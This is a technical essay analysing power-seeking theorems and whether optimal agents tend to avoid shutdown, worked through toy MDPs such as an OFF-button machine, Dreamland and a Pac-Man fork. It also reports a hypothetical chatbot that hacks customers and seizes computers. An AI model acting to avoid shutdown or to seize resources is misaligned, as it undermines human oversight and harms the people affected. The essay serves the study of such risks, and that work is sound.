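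Abel and colleagues also found these failures in small, randomly generated environments, typically with four states and three actions. They tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly all settings some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less similar. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose, and they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a finite environment or reports that none exists.

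*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to reward that is Markov with respect to the same state space that the task uses. If the state also recorded the agent's earlier presses, the reward for the second press could depend on the first, and a Markov reward could express the XOR task.

### Why action histories favour neither button

The counting claim needs a different argument. In the OFF-button machine, there are eight action-observation histories after ON, one for each sequence of three bits. There are also eight after OFF, because different sequences of presses now count as different histories even when the screen stays blank. In a deterministic environment, the presses determine what the screen shows, so the observations add no further histories.

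Swapping ON and OFF at the start of every run, while keeping the three bits fixed, exchanges the utilities of ON-1-0-1 and OFF-1-0-1, and likewise for the other seven pairs. If the best run under a utility function begins with ON, the best run after the swap begins with OFF, and vice versa. For observation histories, the pairing argument worked in only one direction because most active histories had no counterpart after shutdown. Here it works in both directions, so ON and OFF have equally many strict wins in every orbit. Under continuous IID utility, each is optimal with probability 1/2.

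Turner uses the same argument for his pixel-flipping environment, where each of the 10,000 possible first moves, including the fatal one, leads to 10,000⁴⁹ action histories. The argument works in any deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps where the agent has the same number of actions at every step. The equal number of actions is a substantial assumption. If the agent could take no further actions after pressing OFF, there would be one history after OFF and eight after ON. ON would again be optimal for 8/9 of IID utility functions, even though the utility is over action-observation histories.

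Some utility function makes OFF the best choice whether OFF leads to eight histories or one. The existence of such a function therefore does not establish that half of utility functions favour shutdown.

Turner says that optimal policies for utility over action-observation histories tend to look like "random twitching". In the OFF-button machine, if utilities are drawn IID, each of the 16 runs is equally likely to have the highest utility. Across many draws, the optimal presses therefore look like four tosses of a fair coin, and the first three don't help predict the fourth. But an agent with a particular utility function doesn't act randomly, because it carries out the run with the highest utility. Nor do most of these agents choose shutdown, since half of the utility functions favour ON.

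Turner's equal count applies to deterministic environments. He thinks random environments won't produce any interesting tendency either, but says that how the theorems apply depends on how the randomness works, and he doesn't pursue this. In a variation on the machine that is not from his work, randomness makes the counts unequal, which is a reason for caution. Suppose the agent presses ON or OFF and then a single bit. After OFF the screen is blank, but after ON it shows the result of a fair coin toss before the agent chooses the bit. There are two histories after OFF and four after ON, although the agent has two buttons at every step. The coin determines which two of the four are available after ON.

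The orbits no longer split evenly, and they don't all lean the same way:

- If one history has utility 1 and the other five have 0, the orbit has six members. ON is optimal for four of them, because a half chance of getting 1 is better than no chance, and OFF is optimal for two.
- If two histories have utility 0 and the other four have 1, the orbit has fifteen members. OFF is optimal for the two in which both zeros follow the same coin result. ON is optimal for the one in which both zeros follow OFF. The remaining twelve are ties.

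If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, ON is optimal with probability 17/36, or about 47 per cent. The best result after OFF is the higher of two draws, while the expected result after ON is the average of two such maxima. Both have a mean of 2/3, but their distributions differ, which slightly favours OFF here. Randomness can therefore break the exact balance without producing a majority that holds in every orbit. This is compatible with Turner's expectation, but it is only one example.

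### Rewards on actions that still favour ON

One of the existence and counting claims can hold without the other when reward attaches to *state-action pairs*, and so depends on which button the agent presses in which state. No published source appears to work out this case for a machine of this kind, but the calculation is short.

Rewards over action histories can single out any stationary policy, meaning one that chooses its action from the current state alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for a policy gives 1 to its action in each state and 0 to every other action. An agent with any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 earns the maximum at every step by following the policy, and earns less if it deviates in a state it visits. The only ties are with policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues give a task that is inexpressible because of such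 ties.

Suppose, as in the earlier average-reward case, that the agent stays at its final screen forever, but can keep pressing 0 or 1 there with no effect. Each of the three possible final screens has two buttons, so there are two state-action pairs after OFF and four after ON. The agent goes to the pair with the highest reward and repeats that press forever. Under continuous IID reward, each of the six pairs is equally likely to have the highest reward, so ON is optimal with probability 4/6 = 2/3.

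The scaling law gives the same bound in every orbit. One permutation swaps the two blank-screen pairs with the two pairs for the screen showing 0, and another swaps them with the two pairs for the screen showing 1. These copies do not overlap, so N = 2 and ON is at least as good as OFF for 2/3 or more of the variants. Adding actions to the domain doubles the number of rewards on each side but leaves the ratio at two to one.

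Average reward loses some of the expressive power just described because early presses do not affect the average. A designer can still make the agent prefer pressing 1 forever to pressing 0 forever behind a blank screen, but cannot control the early presses. A version in which those presses matter is therefore worth checking. In this version, the episode ends after the fourth press, and the agent adds up the rewards for its four presses, with or without discounting.

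This version has 18 state-action pairs. Eleven are on the ON side: one for pressing ON, two in the next state, and four at each of the last two presses, when the screen shows either 0 or 1. Seven are on the OFF side: one for pressing OFF and two at each later press. Of the 18 variants of a reward function that gives 1 to one pair and 0 to the rest, ON is optimal for 11 and OFF for 7. But a reward function that gives 1 to each of the four presses in OFF-1-0-1 and 0 to all other pairs still makes that run the only optimal one.

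In this version, ON has at least as many strict wins as OFF in every orbit. Suppose a short-sighted agent presses ON and then always presses the button with the higher immediate reward. It collects one reward for pressing ON and then the higher of two previously unused rewards at each of three steps. The best policy after OFF does the same with the rewards on its own side. By symmetry, if any 18 rewards are shuffled over the pairs in every possible way, each is ahead in equally many shuffles. An agent that plans ahead after ON does at least as well as the short-sighted one, because its presses also determine which pairs it can reach next. After OFF, planning ahead doesn't help because every press leads to the same blank screen.

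| Reward domain and criterion | Can reward favour one button over another behind a blank screen? | Share of IID functions favouring ON |
|---|---|---|
| States, average reward | No | 2/3 |
| Observation histories, free utility | No | 8/9 |
| State-action pairs, average reward | Yes | 2/3 |
| Action-observation histories, free utility | Yes | 1/2 |

In this machine, the tendency disappears when each complete run has its own utility and equally many runs follow either first press. Being able to reward useless presses is not enough to remove it.

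### Consequences for coherence arguments

Shah's construction was a reply to *coherence arguments*, which try to infer how a highly capable agent will behave from the fact that it avoids certain mistakes. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. After three trades, it can end up with the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses.

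John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that gives this idea a formal basis. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If an agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences contain no cycles and satisfy certain other axioms, then it acts as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximised expected utility.

The axioms do not specify what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He may have wanted that trip, even though the airline could claim to have pumped money out of him because he ended up where he began. The fruit buyer might likewise value trading in a circle. If outcomes are whole histories, an observer cannot show from behaviour alone that either of them is inconsistent.

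*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's argument from two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Together they imply that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment calls the argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

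Turner establishes one connection by counting preference orderings instead of utility functions. If an ordering satisfies the axioms, it still does after its outcomes are permuted, and permuting the original utilities in the same way gives the new ordering's utility function. Each member of the ordering's orbit therefore corresponds to a member of the utility function's orbit, up to the choice of zero and unit, which doesn't affect any decision. The same share of both orbits favours any given option, so coherent preferences tend to favour preserving options wherever utility functions over the same outcomes do.

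At the OFF-button machine, 2/3 of strict preference rankings favour ON if the agent cares only about the final screen, 8/9 do if it cares about the observation history, and half do if it cares about the action-observation history. So knowing that the agent satisfies the axioms helps us predict its first press only if we also know what its preferences are about.

Turner concludes that where his theorems apply, coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. As with reward functions, the strength of this evidence depends on how plausible each member of an orbit is. In the deterministic action-observation case, coherence provides no evidence about the first press if all members of an orbit are equally plausible.

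The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also do not guarantee that an agent's utility comes from rewards on states or state-action pairs. They provide a utility for each outcome, and if the outcomes are histories, that utility need not break down into a reward for each step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a result that characterises the tasks a Markov reward can express, but only by adding two axioms and one further assumption. The result allows the discounting to vary from one transition to another.

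Grace raises two objections to the view that Shah's construction makes coherence irrelevant. First, coherence could make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, rationalising an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to stay, while the second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Neither car is moving yet, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and resolving it will probably set their car moving.

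Turner's counts make the first objection precise by showing for which outcomes coherent preferences favour one option more often than another. The second objection is correct about agents with identifiable internal preferences. A twitching robot with conflicting preferences may change its behaviour when it resolves the conflict, even though some utility function already fits every twitch. But the direction of the change depends on what the preferences are about, so a premise about their domain is still needed. Grace suspects that pressure towards coherence also pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, but she does not claim to know how strong it is. She notes that many people still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox, a well-known choice between gambles.

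## Can redescribing the states create or remove the tendency?

Redescribing the states can create or remove the tendency, because the theorems count reward functions over states and the modeler chooses what a state records. A more detailed description distinguishes more states, each of which can have its own reward. The tendency to stay active grows if the extra states are reached by staying active, and shrinks or even reverses if they come after shutdown.

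The machine with the OFF button shows how far the count can move. Suppose again that the agent presses ON or OFF and then three bits, stays in its final state forever and maximises average reward. Only the record varies:

| What the final state records | Final states after OFF | Final states after ON | POWER after OFF and after ON | Share of IID reward functions favouring ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
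| The last screen | 1 | 2 | 1/2 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Every screen so far | 1 | 8 | 1/2 and 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Every press so far | 8 | 8 | 8/9 and 8/9 | 1/2 |
| Every press if the agent chose OFF, the last screen if it chose ON | 8 | 2 | 8/9 and 2/3 | 1/5 |

The POWER values assume that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the discount factor is close to 1, so the best of n final states is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The second and third rows put observation histories and action-observation histories, respectively, into the state, so they have the same shares as free utility over those histories. The last row is contrived, but it's a legitimate MDP.

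By definition, the state and action in an MDP must together determine the probabilities of what comes next, so a state sometimes has to include some history. For example, if the next screen depends on the last three screens, the state has to record all three. Turner uses this kind of redescription in *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* to convert environments with a limited memory of the past into equivalent Markov ones. But the definition also allows states to record more detail than the predictions need.

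### The blog that no one reads

In 2021, a commenter with the username ofer used this freedom to argue that POWER gives sensible answers only with a well-chosen distribution of reward functions. The exchange with Turner, in the thread *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, was about whether POWER matches the ordinary idea of power. Ofer imagined a student who describes every action they take in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, two different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the graph of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Under IID reward, all the states the agent can reach at a given step then have equal POWER, including those in which somebody has shut it down.

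Adding a log of presses to the OFF-button machine's states increases their number from 12 to 31. POWER is 8/9 after either first press and 4/5 after any second press. These values change with the discount factor, but the two halves of the tree are still mirror images, so ON and OFF still tie.

Ofer had first described such a tree without the blog, as a complicated environment in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Turner objected that this requires infinitely many states, which the theorems don't cover. He was right if the environment keeps branching forever. If each of N states has moves to at least two different states, there are at least 2N moves in total, but if no two moves lead to the same state, there can be at most N. A finite tree avoids this contradiction because it stops branching, and in the comment that introduced the blog, ofer pointed out that the agent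 can stay forever in whichever final state it reaches.

Turner replied to the blog that including the log is a "really weird" modelling choice. Ofer answered that the log is unnecessary if the environment is complicated enough. If a state lists the location of every atom, different sequences of actions always leave different traces somewhere, so the states form a tree. (The state would also need velocities to predict what comes next.)

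### Turner's reply: the agent's encoding settles the model

Turner gave a fuller reply in a 2021 post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (titled *MDPs are not subjective* on his own site). He writes that he once thought the theorems depended on subjective modelling choices, but that this was wrong. A trained agent receives observations in a definite format, such as camera images or game screens, and outputs actions in another, such as numbers from 1 to 10. If its next observation depends only on its current observation and action, then the two formats and the environment's dynamics determine the MDP, and the modeller has no choice left to make.

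Turner's test case is the ghost in Pac-Man. He considers whether the "game over" state could secretly be five googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). He answers that this is a checkable claim about the agent's encoding, and that it is false. He accepts that if it were true, most reward functions would make it optimal to die at once, because death would offer so many choices.

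A commenter whom Turner calls Adam objected that the subjectivity has only moved to the choice of encoding. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Each direction then leads to one final state, and the preference for going right disappears. Adam thought that the need for good performance rules out encodings this coarse, while the need for simplicity rules out the blog. He expected the acceptable encodings in between to mostly lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

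Turner proposed starting from the real environment, listing the encodings that people might actually give an agent, assigning to each one a distribution over the goals they would probably give that agent, and checking what the theory predicts. This procedure leaves no subjective step, but its answer can differ between encodings. Turner found it plausible that the encoding would make little difference in practice but said that he was not yet claiming it. In the OFF-button machine, the result is 1/2 under one encoding and 8/9 under another.

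The reply refutes the objection that anyone can get any result by relabelling states on paper. It is less helpful for predicting what a system not yet built will do, because nobody knows its encoding. Even a known encoding shows only which distinctions a reward function *could* use. For example, a camera image has millions of pixels, but a reward for winning a game ignores nearly all of them.

### A log that influences nothing

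Ofer argued the point further in the comments on the post. One can add a log to any environment without affecting anything else in it. If the log makes all options equal, then merely keeping a record removes instrumental convergence, which seems absurd.

Turner's answer was to carry the reward functions over from one model to the other. If we draw a reward for each of the three final screens in the machine without the log, then copy it to every logged state with the same screen, the eight final states after OFF all get the same reward. Of the eight after ON, four share a second reward and four share a third. The agent faces the same choice as before, so ON is still optimal with probability 2/3.

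If the modeller instead draws the 16 rewards independently, the probability falls to 1/2, by the equal-count argument for action histories. Counting orbits instead of using IID draws gives the same even split. Adding the log therefore has no effect by itself, and the tendency disappears when the modeller also lets reward depend on the log as freely as on everything else.

This comes close to conceding ofer's original point that the distribution of reward functions has to be chosen well. Turner wrote that the goals people might give an agent are "very structured", so we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice, perhaps when simple reward functions are given more weight. Ofer had proposed the same kind of weighting, but they disagreed about its effect. Ofer argued that few reward functions that depend on past actions have a short description, while Turner argued that there are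 many simple ways to write one.

Both claims are true. A table with a separate reward for every sequence of n binary presses has 2ⁿ entries, and most such tables have no short summary, but some reward functions on the log, such as "1 if the first press was OFF", take one line to describe. The share of reward functions favouring ON depends on how much weight goes to those that ignore the log. In the OFF-button machine, if 90 per cent of the weight goes to IID rewards on the last screen and 10 per cent to IID rewards on the full log, the share is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65. Neither Turner nor ofer estimated the real weights.

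Part of the disagreement was over the definition of instrumental convergence. Ofer described a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. If the state includes every message, even those the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, the state graph is a regular tree. Ofer argued that a capable enough chatbot might still hack the customer and seize computers to secure the payments. Turner replied that this is a fact about one reward function, and that he called a behaviour instrumentally convergent only if most reward functions favour it. Ofer was using Bostrom's looser phrase, "a wide range of final goals". Under Turner's definition, the chatbot's environment has no instrumental convergence, but the chatbot could still be dangerous.

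### Reversible physics and limited observation

Turner also remarks that an environment with time-reversible dynamics and full observability is basically the action-history case, since each sequence of actions leads to a unique state of the world. Dynamics are *time-reversible* in this sense if the present state determines the previous one, and *full observability* means that the agent sees the whole state. An observer who can work backwards from the present state can recover the agent's past actions. Ofer made the same observation, but noted that this method can't distinguish between two actions that would have had exactly the same effect.

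The previous state must be identifiable from the current state alone, without a record of the actions. Being able to undo each action isn't enough. In Turner's pixel-flipping environment, an agent that survives its first move can cancel any flip by repeating it, so its flips are reversible in the everyday sense. But flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 7 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the image doesn't show which flip came first.

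Turner adds that without full observability, reversible dynamics are no longer enough to remove the tendency. Suppose the OFF-button machine contains a hidden tape that stores every press, including those made after OFF. The machine then loses no information about the presses, and it has eight possible complete states after OFF and eight after ON. But the screen is still blank after OFF, so under free utility over observation histories, ON is again optimal with probability 8/9.

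Turner's remark is about utility over observations. Limiting what the agent observes restores the tendency only if its utility depends on those observations alone. An agent that can't see the tape can still know what is on it, because it knows which buttons it pressed. If its reward depended on the tape, it could control what is on the tape after OFF just as well as after ON, and the share would be 1/2.

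The thread has a similar dispute about a security camera. Turner argued that an ordinary recording differs from ofer's log because a dead agent can no longer affect what the camera films, whereas the log goes on recording its choices "supernaturally". Ofer replied that one could imagine a robot shut in a box, unable to influence anything outside, while a log still detects what it does. The camera corresponds to the second row of the table above, where the record stops at shutdown and strengthens the tendency, and the log corresponds to the third, where the record continues and removes it. Whether a robot moving about in a sealed box counts as shut down depends on whether its objective could depend on what happens in the box.

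### Dreamland

The opposite manipulation adds states after shutdown until they outnumber those on the active side. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) starts from the eight-state environment with rooms A and B on the left, rooms C and D on the right, and a dead end that represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the dead end with Dreamland, a network of states where the agent can step from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either pair of rooms, so most reward functions favour Dreamland over going left and over going right at every discount factor.

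The claim is correct if the agent can also stay in a Dreamland state, as it can in rooms C and D. Dreamland then needs only three states to be "large enough". The permutation swaps the state where the agent enters Dreamland with the entrance on the right, and the other two Dreamland states with C and D. All the conditions of Proposition 6.9 hold, and the agent has an extra option in Dreamland because it can stay in the state where it entered.

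The majority grows as Dreamland is given more states. If the agent maximises average reward and state rewards are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, a Dreamland of 96 states contains the highest of the 100 rewards that matter with probability 96/100, so entering it is optimal at least 96 per cent of the time. When Dreamland was a single dead end, entering it was optimal at most 40 per cent of the time, because the agent would rather stay in B, C or D whenever one of them had the highest of the five rewards.

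Thorstad uses this example to pose a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They may accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, since engineers could teach AI systems about Dreamland and the systems would go there. Or they may say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this response, but he thinks it means giving up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

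Turner had already accepted the equivalent of the first answer when he wrote that five googolplex game-over states would make most optimal policies die immediately. But this doesn't mean engineers would have an easy fix, because building Dreamland changes the environment but not the agent's reward function. An agent rewarded for picking fruit gets nothing from any of the 96 kinds of sheep-counting, so it has no reason to go there. Only an agent whose reward varies between them would have a reason to go, and an engineer who could instil that preference could probably reward shutdown directly.

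The count is also doubtful because Thorstad's states are internal processes, which an agent could presumably run outside Dreamland too. Suppose the agent can run any of the 96 processes in room C or room D, and a state records both the room and the process. Going right would then lead to 192 final states and going to Dreamland to 96, so going right is better with probability 2/3. Dreamland would lead to more final states only if it offered distinctions unavailable anywhere else, and sheep-counting isn't an obvious example.

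### Merging states that differ in nothing relevant

A modeller can merge two states without changing any decision if every objective under consideration gives them the same reward and the same futures are open from both, ignoring differences that don't affect reward under any of those objectives. Dreamland always meets the condition about futures, because from each of its states the agent can reach all the others and nothing else. If every objective also gives the same reward to all kinds of sheep-counting, the modeller can merge Dreamland into a single dead end, which restores the original count.

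Merging the 96 Dreamland states assumes that they have equal reward, so every permutation must keep their rewards equal. Swapping room C's reward with that of only one Dreamland state would make them unequal. The permutation must instead swap C's reward with the reward that all 96 share. This is an instance of Turner and Tadepalli's requirement that every permuted reward function be one the model allows.

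The indifference need not be perfect. Suppose that the rewards in Dreamland all lie between 0.50 and 0.51, while those of C and D are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Adding states to Dreamland can then raise its best reward by at most 0.01, and never above 0.51. C and D both fall below 0.51 with probability 0.51², or about 26 per cent, so going right beats Dreamland at least about 74 per cent of the time, however many states Dreamland has.

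Thorstad is therefore right that the shape of the graph can't carry the conclusion alone. A dead end and a large network can represent the same shutdown, and the theorem gives opposite verdicts on them until someone says which differences matter. But counting survives the addition of that premise. What the defender loses is the claim to need no assumptions about what agents want. (Thorstad's separate objection, that permuted versions of a goal say little about how a given agent will behave, applies whichever states one counts.)

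The premise also has to apply to both sides. A defender who merges the states of Dreamland because the agent doesn't care which sheep it counts must also ask whether the agent cares about the difference between C and D. If it doesn't, C and D merge too. Each direction may then lead to a single final state, as in Adam's version of Pac-Man, which would remove the tendency to stay active.

Merging states also resolves the action-log objection when the log is irrelevant. If no objective depends on the student's blog, states that differ only in the blog are interchangeable, and merging them brings the logged machine's 31 states back to 12. But if the student's examiners read the blog, some plausible objectives depend on it, and those states can't be merged.

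The atom-by-atom description is harder to handle because it has no separate component to delete. The modeller instead needs a rule for deciding which arrangements of atoms count as the same outcome. Turner suggested in the earlier thread that one should describe the world using the concepts a planning agent has learned, and expected this to restore the ordinary judgments about power. This is a reasonable research proposal, but the theorems don't specify those concepts.

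The replies about encoding and merging can also conflict. If an agent's inputs distinguish 96 kinds of sheep-counting, they are 96 states under the encoding reply, and most reward functions over the agent's states send it to Dreamland. Under the merging reply, they are one state if the agent's possible objectives ignore the differences. A defender who uses the encoding to dismiss the googolplex of ghosts and then merges states to dismiss Dreamland is applying a different rule to each case. Merging is the better rule for predicting behaviour because it follows the agent's objectives, which determine what the agent does. The encoding still sets a limit, since a reward computed from the agent's inputs can't depend on a distinction those inputs lack.

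### What a user of the theorems must state

Anyone who applies a power-seeking theorem to a real system should therefore specify which distinctions both the active and shutdown states record, and explain why the system's objectives could depend on each one. Saying that reward is a function of the state isn't enough, because that is true of all four rows of the first table.

For the OFF-button machine, an adequate statement might be that the states record only the last screen, because the designers compute reward from a photograph of the screen taken after the final press. That supports the figure of 2/3. If they used a video of the screen instead, and reward could depend on the whole sequence, the figure would be 8/9. If they computed reward from a log of the agent's key presses, including those made after OFF, it would be 1/2. These figures still assume that all arrangements of rewards over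 the recorded states are equally likely, which needs a separate justification.

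## How does a discount factor near zero weaken the tendency?

A small discount factor weakens the option-preserving tendency because the options that make staying active worthwhile lie in the future, to which a myopic agent gives little weight. If the environment is deterministic and state rewards are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, the tendency to prefer one next state over another disappears in the limit as γ goes to 0. Outside those conditions, even an extremely myopic agent can tend to stay active.

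### The even split at γ = 0

Turner and colleagues proved in Corollary 45 of the 2020 version of their paper that no instrumental convergence exists at γ = 0 when the environment is deterministic and state rewards are continuous and IID. The 2021 version keeps the reasoning as an illustration. At γ = 0, an agent in their eight-state environment is as likely to find it optimal to go left as right, even though there is more to do on the right.

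Thorstad restates the model with reward from the current state and 0 ≤ γ < 1. When γ = 0, the return is just the reward for the state the agent already occupies, so every action is optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore define the optimal policies at 0 as the limit of the optimal policies as γ shrinks to 0. This limit exists because, in a finite MDP, the set of optimal policies for a given reward function changes only finitely many times as γ varies, so it is the same for all small enough positive γ.

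Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to a state with reward 0.6 or to one with reward 0.5. The first gives 0.1 more reward at the next step. With discount factor γ, later rewards can favor the second by at most γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ), discounted to that step. This is less than 0.1 whenever γ is below 1/11, so the agent then moves to the state with reward 0.6, regardless of which states it could reach from either one.

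In the limit as the discount factor approaches zero, the agent always moves to the next state with the highest reward. If there are m possible next states, each has a 1/m chance of having the highest reward. In the eight-state environment, going left, going right and entering the dead end are each optimal with probability 1/3.

Any tendency at a larger γ must therefore come from reward functions whose optimal first move changes as γ rises. If an environment has no such reward functions, the split is even at every γ. This is the case when an agent chooses once among several terminal states, because each choice gives a constant stream of rewards, and the stream with the highest reward is best at every γ.

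### A corridor before the options

The 2020 version also has a result about delay, Proposition 21. Suppose a state has only one way forward, and so do the states after it, until the agent reaches a state s* after ℓ steps. Under IID rewards, the POWER of the first state is

(1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER(s*, γ)

The agent passes through ℓ states that it can't avoid, the last of which is s*. Their rewards all have the same average, and their weights, (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on, add up to 1 − γ^ℓ. The remaining weight, γ^ℓ, applies to the rewards the agent can get after s*. Since the agent can do at least as well as average when it has a choice, adding unavoidable states before that choice never raises POWER and usually lowers it.

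POWER doesn't directly give the share of reward functions that favour an action, but we can calculate that share in a variation (not from the papers) on the machine with the OFF button. If the agent presses OFF, it enters one state and stays there forever. If it presses ON, it passes through k corridor states, one per step, and then chooses one of n rooms, where it stays forever. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

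Let r be the reward of the OFF state, c₁ to c_k the rewards in the corridor, and M the highest reward among the rooms. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pressing OFF returns γr + γ²r + γ³r + ..., leaving out the reward for the starting state, which is the same for both buttons. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this into r.
2. Multiplying the return from ON by the same factor gives W = (1 − γ)(c₁ + γc₂ + ... + γ^(k−1) c_k) + γ^k M. The agent does better with ON whenever W is greater than r.
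3. The weights in W add up to 1, so W also lies between 0 and 1. As r is uniform and independent of W, the chance that r falls below a given value of W is that value. The probability that ON is optimal is therefore the average of W.
4. Each corridor reward averages 1/2, and these rewards have a total weight of 1 − γ^k. The best of n rooms averages n/(n + 1), with weight γ^k.

ON is therefore optimal with probability

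(1 − γ^k)/2 + γ^k · n/(n + 1)

For nine rooms, this simplifies to 0.5 + 0.4γ^k:

| γ | 1 corridor state | 10 corridor states | 50 corridor states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.639 | 0.502 |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.862 | 0.742 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding rooms can raise M only towards 1, so the lead over an even split can't exceed γ^k/2. With 50 corridor states and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 0.0026, so even with a million rooms at the end, the agent would choose ON for only slightly more than half of reward functions. An agent that maximises average reward would choose ON here for all but about one in a million reward functions.

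With one corridor state and nine rooms, about 41 per cent of reward functions favour OFF when γ is near 0 and ON when γ is near 1. For these functions, the corridor is worse than the OFF state but at least one room is better. Fewer than 1 per cent switch from ON to OFF, because this requires the corridor to be better than the OFF state and all nine rooms to be worse.

In the same case, pressing ON gains POWER even in the limit as γ goes to 0, but only half of reward functions make it optimal in that limit. From the single corridor state, the agent chooses directly among nine rooms, so its POWER there is 0.9 at every γ, while its POWER in the OFF state is always 0.5. POWER leaves out the reward of the state the agent has just entered, which is the reward that determines a myopic agent's choice.

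### Direction and size

The numbers so far measure the tendency's size. Proposition 6.9 establishes its direction and holds at every discount factor, and its strict form holds at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. So where the proposition's conditions are met, a small γ can make the majority very slim but can't reverse it.

The original OFF-button machine, with three bits after the first press, meets these conditions if each state records the step number and the screen. Suppose rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent stays in its final state forever. The probability that ON is optimal approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 0, is about 0.52 at γ = 0.1, and approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. The increase at γ = 0.1 is small because the agent's first extra choice, between a screen showing 0 and a screen showing 1, comes one step after the press and so counts for a tenth as much.

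The machine with the corridor doesn't meet the conditions because its two options, like those at the Pac-Man fork, differ in timing. The formula still gives ON at least half of all draws, but that result depends on the uniform distribution, and individual orbits can favor the other option.

Pac-Man at the fork is a corridor with one state and two rooms. Let γ be 1/2, and distribute the rewards 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0 over the fork, the corridor, the ghost, the cherry and the apple in all 120 possible ways. Going right is worth the average of the corridor's reward and the better fruit's reward, and going left is worth the ghost's reward:

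| Reward on the ghost | Variants favouring left | Variants favouring right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24 | 0 |
| 14 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 70 | 50 |

At γ = 1/2, going to the ghost is better for Pac-Man under most variants of the reward function. As γ approaches 1, going right is better under 80 of the 120 variants in the same orbit. At γ = 1/2, the corridor's reward has as much weight as all the reward from staying with the fruit. The highest rewards in this orbit are close together and the lowest are far apart, so a high reward at the fruit can't make up for a low one in the corridor.

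Random draws can reverse the majority for the same reason. Suppose each reward is 1 minus a penalty, and the penalties vary over so many orders of magnitude that the larger of any two is nearly always far larger. (Formally, let each penalty be 10 to the power −u, with u uniform between 0 and some very large number.) At any fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1, pressing ON is then better only if the corridor and the best room both have smaller penalties than the OFF state. The probability of this is close to 1/2 − 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) for n rooms, which is 5/12 for two rooms and 0.49 for nine. The agent can choose among the rooms, but it must pass through the corridor, which may have a large penalty of its own.

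When the copies match in both timing and outcomes, it is a theorem that a small γ only shrinks the tendency. When the options come later on one side, whether this holds depends on the reward distribution, and the uniform distribution happens to favour ON.

### Discount factors that change the ranking

A ranking of states by POWER can also depend on γ. The 2020 version by Turner and colleagues includes an example in which the order switches at γ = 2/3. Two simple states give the same switching point. From the first, the agent moves directly to either of two terminal states. From the second, it must go through one intermediate state before choosing among three terminal states.

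With uniform rewards, the POWER of the first state is the average of the better of two draws, which is 2/3 at every γ. By the delay formula, the POWER of the second state is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. The two are equal at γ = 2/3, so two options now give more POWER than three options later only when γ is below 2/3.

If the agent must choose between entering these two states, the discount factor also affects which one is optimal for more reward functions. The second state is optimal with probability 1/2 in the limit at γ = 0, about 0.485 at γ = 0.1, and 3/5 in the limit at γ = 1. An impatient agent tends to take fewer options sooner. Such agents tend to close options off if "keeping options open" is defined by the number of final states, but to keep them open if only the choices available at the next step count. The discount factor determines which definition fits the agent's behaviour.

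The discount factor also limits how much POWER can differ between neighboring states. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction with certainty in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.9, which rules out very little.

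In the eight-state environment, for example, the agent can stay in room B but not in room A, and B has more POWER than A by (1 − γ)/(6(1 + γ)). This difference approaches 1/6 as γ approaches 0, but it is less than 0.01 at γ = 0.9, because a patient agent loses little by being in the wrong room for one step. Only changes that are slow or impossible to undo, such as shutdown, can make a large difference to a very patient agent's POWER. A myopic agent's POWER depends mainly on the exits from its current room.

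### What myopia doesn't remove

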